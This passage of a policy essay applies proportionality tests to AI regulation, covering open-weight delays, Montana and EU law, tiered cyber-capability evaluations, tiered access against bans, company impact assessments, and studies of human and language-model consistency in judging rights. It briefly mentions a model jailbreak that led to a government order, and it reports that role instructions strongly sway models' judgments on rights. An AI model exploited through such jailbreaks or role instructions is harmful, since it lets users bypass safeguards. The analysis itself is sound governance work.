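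The case for delay is therefore much stronger for open weights than for a hosted model, even when the two are equally capable. It also depends on somebody using the time to learn something. A three-month delay in which nobody runs a test loses the same 30 points and leaves the regulator no better off, unless defenders use the time to prepare. *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) discusses a related proposal that governments facing deep uncertainty about AI should aggressively build the institutional capacity to respond.

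### Montana's standard and the EU's

Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) reverses the precautionary presumption. Any government action that restricts people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The Act defines computational resources broadly enough to include software and machine learning. Its test is close to the strict scrutiny that American courts apply to limits on speech. Legislators in New Hampshire have proposed adding a similar right to their state constitution.

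The Act binds Montana's authorities, not the federal government, so it could not have stopped Commerce's order. If Montana itself banned a model, preventing mass deaths would surely be a compelling interest. But because of the word "demonstrably", officials who could show only that a catastrophe was conceivable would probably lose, and so might officials with decent but incomplete evidence.

Under EU law, a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains that regulators have some discretion when applying this test requires a complex assessment of evidence that a court could not make better in hindsight. A measure fails the balance requirement only if its burden clearly outweighs its benefit. On the same incomplete evidence, a Montana court might therefore strike down a ban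 that the EU's Court of Justice would uphold.

That discretion has conditions. *Technische Universität München* (1991), one of the rulings that Mougan and colleagues cite, concerned a university that wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free. The Court accepted that the European Commission needed room to judge technical questions, but required it to examine the facts carefully and impartially, hear the person affected and give adequate reasons. It annulled the Commission's decision because the Commission had not done so. A letter like the one Anthropic received, which the company says gave no details of the security concern, would have been very unlikely to meet those requirements.

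EU judges are also stricter when a measure seriously restricts privacy or expression, as the data-retention cases show. The Court would apply the lenient standard to a developer who objected only to the cost of complying, but a researcher whom a ban prevented from publishing might persuade it to apply the stricter one. The choice between Montana's law and the EU's therefore matters most when a measure mainly burdens business.

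### Proportionality in testing models

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the Commission's AI Office, ask how much testing a regulator may demand. They wrote in a personal capacity, after workshops that the office had organised.

They consider an evaluation suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. It should reflect real conditions, detect meaningful changes in the model's performance, address the specific danger and follow sound measurement practice. A regulator learns little from a test that every new model passes with full marks or that every model fails completely.

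An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation gives at least as much information for a smaller burden, which includes staff time, computing costs and disruption to the company's business. This is the strict reading of necessity, and it excludes only wasteful tests. The remaining tests range from those that impose a small burden and reveal a little to those that impose a large burden and reveal a lot, and the regulator chooses among them at the balancing step.

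Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with three existing tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software:

| Test | What the model has to do | Burden | What the result shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HonestCyberEval | Work on code segments that contain planted flaws | Low | Failure is informative, success only a weak sign of danger |
| BountyBench | Carry out varied tasks in conditions closer to those of security experts | Higher | Degrees of ability and different kinds of failure |
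| CyberGym | Find and exploit flaws across a larger and more diverse set | Apparently the highest | More statistically reliable evidence about realistic attacks |

They suggest starting with the cheapest tests and moving to the others only if the model succeeds or other signs of danger appear. Evaluators keep testing until they are confident enough in their risk estimate, which Mougan and colleagues connect to the precautionary principle. Uncertainty leads to more tests before it leads to a ban. This largely avoids Sunstein's objection, because society loses much less from an extra test than from a withdrawn model.

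The scheme works only if tests that use few resources don't miss dangerous models. A model may fail to show a dangerous capability because the testers prompted it badly or gave it poor tools, so Mougan and colleagues would rule out elevated risk only after a convincing and unambiguous failure. They also concede that nobody has established how much information is enough, or how to weigh it against the burden. A regulator who knows exactly what a model can do must still decide who may use it.

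Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* recommends a similar sequence for deciding which models to regulate. The computing power used in training is easy to measure in advance, but it is only a rough screen because later training can add dangerous abilities without crossing a computing-power threshold. Regulators should therefore combine it with tests of what the model can do and also consider how the developer releases the model.

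### Tiered access against a full ban

Suppose a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, and criminals would use it to carry out 100 serious attacks a year if it were available to anyone without safeguards. A legislature can ban the model or limit its dangerous abilities to vetted defenders. Either law could define its aim and scope clearly enough to pass the first step.

A ban is suitable only to the extent that attackers cannot use a substitute. If 60 of the 100 attacks would happen anyway with a rival model, the ban prevents 40 and still contributes to its aim. If the rival models were just as good, as Anthropic found for the jailbreak in June, it would prevent almost none. Substitution is a realistic concern. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration left open models outside its framework, which relies on developers' cooperation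 and was not built for laboratories in rival countries. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) adds that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

With tiered access, 62 attacks go ahead instead of the 60 under the ban, because criminals steal some approved accounts. If vetted defenders use the model to stop six of these attacks, only 56 succeed. Tiered access then prevents more harm than the ban and restricts fewer people, so the ban fails even the strict reading of necessity. If the defenders stopped none, the ban would be slightly more effective and would meet the strict reading, but a court that accepted a small loss of safety would still require tiered access.

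The June order looks hard to justify on this analysis, because the government accepted tiered access for Mythos after two weeks and a better safeguard for Fable. A short suspension might still have been necessary while officials investigated, if they had good evidence that the jailbreak was as dangerous as Sacks said. They could also have given Anthropic time to separate foreign users from American ones, or asked it to block only the tasks in question for all users.

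Banning a model that could help someone create a pandemic can save more lives than limiting it to vetted scientists. Suppose those scientists would save 100 lives a year with the model, and a pandemic would kill 10 million people. A ban would then save more lives on average if the scientists' access adds more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a pandemic, whether through a stolen account or a malicious scientist.

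| Chance per year | Expected deaths per year | Option with fewer expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | Ban |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | Tie |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | Tiered access |

A judge could not determine from any existing record which row is right. Tests can narrow the question by showing whether the model helps a trained biologist significantly more than textbooks and weaker models already do. The ban would prevent little if the model does not. If it does, a temporary ban is defensible while the company improves its vetting, provided the government publishes its reasons and needs fresh evidence to renew the ban. A developer that wants to publish the weights should run those tests first, because it cannot vet the people using copies that are already in strangers' hands.

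## Who does the weighing

Judges developed the proportionality test to review state actions, but in AI oversight a company usually makes the first decision and often the only one. It sets the scanner's threshold, writes the rules for refusals and chooses which scientists may use an unrestricted model. A court may not examine these decisions until years later, if at all.

### Courts and legislatures

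When judges do review a measure, they may accept another body's judgment on a question they could have decided themselves, which lawyers call deference. They defer mainly because Parliament has a democratic mandate to choose between competing values, or because a specialised agency may understand the facts better than a court.

The European Court of Human Rights has its own form of deference, the margin of appreciation, which leaves each state some room to decide what the Convention requires in local conditions. The best-known example is *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976). An English court had convicted a publisher under the obscenity laws for *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a guide for schoolchildren with a section on sex. The European Court found no violation of freedom of expression. It reasoned that European countries had no uniform conception of morals and that national authorities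 knew their own societies better than it did.

The margin is narrower when a measure affects an important part of someone's private life, or when most European states agree on a standard. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the Court ruled against the indefinite storage of DNA and fingerprints from people who were arrested but not convicted. It added that a state claiming a pioneer role in new technologies bears "special responsibility" for striking the right balance. Without that remark, the first government to order chatbot scanning could argue that its margin was wide because Europe had no common standard yet.

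Alexy builds deference into his weight formula. If the two sides come out equal, the constitution neither requires nor forbids the measure, and the legislature may choose. For the chat scanner, the two sides tie when the evidence is only plausible, so a court should uphold a statute whether it orders the scan or forbids it. Ties are common because the scale is so coarse. Of the 729 possible combinations of six factors with three grades each, 141 (19%) are ties.

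A court can also defer to parliament twice without noticing. Suppose the evidence for the scanner is only "not evidently false", so that privacy wins with a weight of 2. If the judges accept parliament's view that the scan is a moderate interference rather than a serious one, the weight falls to 1, which is a tie. They then defer again, and the scan stands. To avoid this, they could grade the interference themselves and defer to parliament only if their own grading produces a tie.

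A company has a weaker claim to deference than a parliament or an agency. Nobody elected its reviewers, and although its engineers may know the scanner better than any judge, the company has a stake in the answer. A court could still give it some deference on technical questions if it met the standards of care and fairness that EU judges set in the microscope case.

### Whether rights bind companies

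A court can review a company's choices only if the user has a right that applies against the company as well as the state. European law offers several ways to establish such a right.

Under the doctrine of indirect effect, judges interpret ordinary private law in the light of constitutional rights. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court established the doctrine in 1958, in a case about Erich Lüth, who had called for a boycott of a film by Veit Harlan, the director of the Nazi propaganda film *Jud Süß*. Film companies had obtained an order against Lüth under the civil code. The Constitutional Court overturned it because the lower court had not given enough weight to his freedom of expression.

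In 2021 Germany's highest civil court applied similar reasoning to Facebook, which had deleted users' posts as hate speech. The court held that Facebook could forbid posts that the law allows. But its terms were invalid because they did not require it to tell users about a deletion, or to warn them and consider their reply before blocking their accounts. Chatbot terms that let a company ban users without explanation might be invalid for the same reason.

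Another way is to hold the state responsible for failing to protect people from a company. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a private employer monitored an engineer's Yahoo Messenger account and dismissed him for sending personal messages. He could not sue the company in the European Court of Human Rights, so he complained that Romania's courts had not protected him, and the Grand Chamber agreed. It told national courts to consider whether the employer had given notice, how far it had intruded, what reasons it had, whether a milder method would have worked, what the consequences were for the employee, and what safeguards existed. This is close to a full proportionality test for private monitoring, although an employee depends on his employer more than most users depend on a chatbot.

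EU legislation also binds some companies directly. Under the GDPR, a company that relies on its "legitimate interests" to process personal data must check that the user's rights and interests do not override them. Article 14(4) of the Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries to apply and enforce their terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to users' fundamental rights. Private companies must therefore apply a public-law standard. But the article refers to applying and enforcing restrictions, so how far it governs the content of the rules is open to dispute. It is also unclear whether the article covers chatbots, as it is with the Act's duty to report threats to life.

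The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to all companies but are not legally binding. Under them, companies should identify the harm they may do to people's rights, act on what they find, track the results and report on them. A company that cannot address everything at once should start with the most severe harms, judged by how grave they are, how many people they affect and whether they can be put right. According to the commentary, good work elsewhere does not make up for a failure to respect rights. For example, a chatbot company's free service for schools would not offset the harm of wrongly reporting a user.

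Meta voluntarily funds an Oversight Board whose members test its content decisions for legality, legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality. In 2021 the board upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected that Meta had set no time limit. A chatbot company could give a similar board power over bans and non-emergency police referrals.

### Assessing rights in advance

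All these routes lead to a review after the company has acted. Impact assessments are meant to make whoever builds or uses a system consider rights before anyone suffers harm.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from some deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. It covers public bodies and private providers of public services that use high-risk systems from Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. It also covers anyone who uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

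- how it will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what harm they might suffer;
- how humans will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. Article 27 would probably not cover the company with the chat scanner, because it is a private business that scans on its own account. The list also omits two questions a court would ask, namely what good the system does and whether something milder would work. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, suggests adding them as a final step. The deployer would ask whether the interference is needed, and whether the benefits justify the risks when it could reach the same goal without AI.

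*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Alessandro Mantelero, 2024) proposes a template with three stages: scoping the system and the rights it may affect, analysing the risks, and managing them. In the analysis, the assessor rates likelihood and severity separately for each right. Likelihood combines the probability of harm with exposure, the share of the people concerned whom the harm could reach. Severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to overcome it. The assessor uses grids to convert these ratings into a level of risk, and repeats the rating after planning safeguards.

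The template separates harms that an expected-risk score would merge. The scan is certain and affects every user, but each intrusion is small. A wrongful police search is improbable and affects very few people, but it is grave and hard to undo. Mantelero also refuses to add up the results for different rights, so a low risk to one cannot hide a high risk to another. The system's purpose is considered only after the ratings, as a competing interest that the law may recognise as a justification.

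The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty opened for signature in September 2024, is more general. Article 16 requires states to ensure that someone assesses and mitigates the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States must also consider whether to impose a ban or moratorium on some uses. The treaty covers public authorities and private companies acting for them, but lets each state choose how to address the risks from other companies. It exempts activities that protect national security.

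In November 2024 the Council of Europe's AI committee adopted a method for such assessments, called HUDERIA. It has four parts:

1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The assessor studies the system and its setting, identifies the rights at stake and decides whether a fuller assessment is needed.
2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The assessor consults people whom the system may affect.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** The assessor rates each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability.
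4. **Mitigation plan.** The assessor looks first for ways to avoid the harm, then to reduce it, and then to restore or compensate the people affected.

The assessor repeats the process as the system or its setting changes. The main advantage of this process over Article 27 is consultation, which Article 27's list does not include. A company that consulted crime novelists and Turkish-speaking teenagers would hear about wrong flags that its own staff might not anticipate. It should also consult people who have lost relatives to violence.

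| Instrument | Who uses it | Legal status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 27 assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | Binding, but applies only from 2 December 2027 |
| Mantelero's template | Any assessor | A scholar's proposal |
| Framework Convention | States | Binds a party only after ratification and entry into force, which takes five ratifications; the EU signed in September 2024 |
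| HUDERIA | Any government or company that chooses to | Non-binding guidance |

### What providers and deployers do now

The rights agency's study shows that practice was far from these methods before the duties took effect. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, its researchers interviewed 38 people in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden: 11 providers of AI systems, 10 deployers, 5 people whose organisations were both, and 12 experts. The systems concerned asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. Eighteen members of the public also gave their views in interviews or small focus groups.

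None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some tested for bias. Nobody working on education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in policing mentioned the presumption of innocence. FRA found more awareness of discrimination than in its 2020 study, but this did not necessarily lead to better assessments.

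Interviewees also disagreed about whether their systems were high-risk, sometimes when discussing the same system. That is worrying because Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt its own system, which leaves room for risk hacking. Interviewees relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks, but FRA (2025) warns in its press release that oversight is not enough without other safeguards.

The sample is small, and the agency does not call it representative. None of the 26 providers and deployers had a structured assessment, but even if they had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with about one in nine having one. Most of the interviews took place soon after the Act's adoption, when guidance was still missing. Several interviewees wanted templates and training, which suggests that ignorance was a larger part of the problem than bad faith. Even if a school uses a template that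 covers the right to education, someone still has to decide how many wrongly graded pupils are too many.

### The objection to delegation

Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) argue in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* that companies should not decide what a right means in a given setting, which errors matter most or how much remaining risk is acceptable. Assessing a risk to rights requires these decisions, which courts and legislatures normally make. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, many of them fell to private standards bodies and to the companies that develop AI.

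Choosing a fairness measure is a technical decision that can also be a decision about rights. Suppose teenagers are a tenth as likely as adults to be planning violence, and the chat scanner catches the same share of planners in both groups. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent people in each group, a flag on a teenager is about a tenth as likely to be correct. To make flags equally reliable, the company would have to flag innocent adults at ten times the rate of innocent teenagers. It cannot equalize both the rate of wrongful flags and the reliability of flags, so an engineer who picks one measure is choosing between two ideas of equal treatment.

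Orwat and colleagues think the proportionality test changes when a company applies it, because the company weighs other people's rights against its own profits instead of asking, as a court would, whether a public interest justifies the loss to a right. Companies will also disagree about how much loss is acceptable, although everyone is supposed to have the same rights. Standards bodies are little better in their view, because they have no democratic mandate, give well-funded participants an advantage and have little experience with fundamental rights.

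The final Act met this objection only in part. Lawmakers added Article 27, which requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights, but deployers may do this themselves. Most providers of Annex III systems also check their own compliance, including how they manage risks to rights. The rights agency concludes that self-assessment works only alongside independent bodies with enough money and expertise. Article 77 gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights access to the documentation they need for their work.

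Defenders of advance assessment can reply that courts act too late. Orwat and colleagues accept much of this, pointing out that people often cannot detect or prove what an opaque system has done to them. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a report from the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, includes SyRI among its examples of harm. This Dutch system combined government data to find people who might be committing welfare fraud. Its rules dated from 2014, and a court in The Hague did not strike them down until 2020.

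Courts also decide one case at a time. Suppose the chat scanner's reviewers refer 500 innocent users to the police each year, 1% of them sue, and a judgment takes three years. The company will have referred 1,500 innocent people by the time a judge decides the first five cases. Those five will probably come from people with money, persistence or an unusually bad experience, so the judge will learn little from them about the other 1,495. People who never learn that their chats were scanned will not sue over it.

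Some courts act before a law takes effect, as the French Constitutional Council did when it struck down the social media ban. But the Council reviews statutes, so a company's referral policy never comes before it. Turning the policy into a statute would therefore bring earlier review and a public debate.

The reply shows that somebody has to assess rights before a system is in use, but not that the company should also decide how much harm to rights is acceptable. Search engines offer a partial model. Since *Google Spain* (2014), Google has had to weigh people's privacy against the public's interest in the information when they ask it to remove links about them. But EU judges set the standard, and people whose requests Google refuses can go to a data protection authority or a court. Parliament could likewise set the scanner's threshold for reporting users, while the company measured the scanner's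 error rates and an independent body checked them.

### Whether the test makes people more impartial

Moving a decision from a company to a court removes the profit motive, but the judge's own politics can still affect the decision. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, a project led by the Israel Democracy Institute began with the hypothesis that structuring policy analysis in certain ways, including with elements of the proportionality test, could reduce bias and better protect rights.

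In an experiment from this project, reported in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), 331 Israeli legal experts judged a military plan to kill suspected terrorists. About half were studying for a master's degree in law, and the rest worked in the public and private sectors. Each read one of 16 versions, which differed in the plan's goal and in the danger to other people. They answered yes-or-no questions about whether the goal was worthy, the plan was effective, the harm to rights was minimal and the balance was adequate, then rated the plan's overall proportionality.

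Approval of the killing rose by 20 percentage points when the goal was to prevent an attack rather than to punish one, and by nearly 24 points when the target was outside a built-up area. But the severity of the attack it would prevent made no detectable difference, although a risk regulator would consider severity essential.

Judgments also varied with politics: the estimated chance that a participant would find the plan proportionate was 91% for hawks, 78% for people in the centre and 52% for doves. The facts shifted the judgments of hawks and doves by similar amounts, so the two groups seem to have started from different positions rather than read the evidence differently. Requiring a yes to all four questions, instead of to the balancing question alone, lowered approval, as expected from a test with more ways to fail. It did not narrow the political gap, which was if anything slightly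 wider.

This is weaker evidence against the test than it seems. Every participant answered all four questions, so the researchers compared different ways of counting the same person's answers. No control group judged the plan without the structured questions, so the experiment cannot show whether the questions made everyone somewhat more impartial. Targeted killing is also an unusually divisive subject in Israel, and the participants knew their answers would have no consequences.

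In *Necessity or balancing*, people protected rights better when they answered the necessity question than when they answered the balancing question, so which question people answer may matter more than how many they answer. The same project also studied six of the world's highest courts. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of the project concludes that people often reduce the test to balancing in practice, and recommends strengthening the other steps.

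Signing a declaration may also help. In two experiments on the right to demonstrate, *Ideological bias in constitutional judgments* (Kantorowicz-Reznichenko, Kantorowicz and Weinshall, 2022) traced ideological bias to favouritism towards people's own side. Participants who first signed a declaration to be impartial, or to put constitutional rights first, were less inclined to disfavour the other side. The researchers found no evidence that temporarily hiding who the demonstrators were had the same effect. A company could ask its reviewers to sign such a declaration at almost no cost, though nobody has shown that the effect lasts through months of reading flagged chats.

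### Whether language models judge consistently

Some companies, including OpenAI, already give part of this work to AI models. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) tested how 11 major models respond when a government limits a right. They wrote 144 scenarios with the help of GPT-4.1, covering 24 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, two levels of severity and three settings: normal times, civil unrest and a natural disaster. They also translated the scenarios into seven other languages. Scores ran from 1, for strongly rejecting the restriction, to 5, for strongly endorsing it.

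As a court would want, the models accepted minor restrictions more readily than severe ones and generally accepted more restrictions during a natural disaster. But they also accepted more restrictions in Chinese and Hindi than in English, although the facts were the same. GPT-3.5, an old model, scored 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. All the models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones. Some gave different answers depending on whether they had to choose a number or write a paragraph.

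Instructions had the largest effect. The researchers told each model to act as a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority. In English, switching between the two moved the average score by 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B, which normally scored a cautious 2.27, came close to 5 when told to defend authority. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under the same instruction.

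A model that adopts a role when told to is partly following instructions, so this does not prove that its ordinary judgments are unstable. It does mean that whoever writes the instructions can decide much of the outcome. If a company tells a model to put public safety first when it reviews flagged chats, the company has done most of the weighing before the model reads any of them.

The exact scores should be read with some caution, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the scenarios and graded the written answers, and two human graders gave identical scores to only 56% of a sample. Machine translation may explain part of the difference between languages. Samway and colleagues queried the models between June and October 2025, and the leading companies have since replaced most of them. A company can run a similar check on its current reviewer by giving it one flagged chat in several languages and under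 slightly different instructions. If the recommendation changes from dismissing the flag to calling the police, a person should decide.
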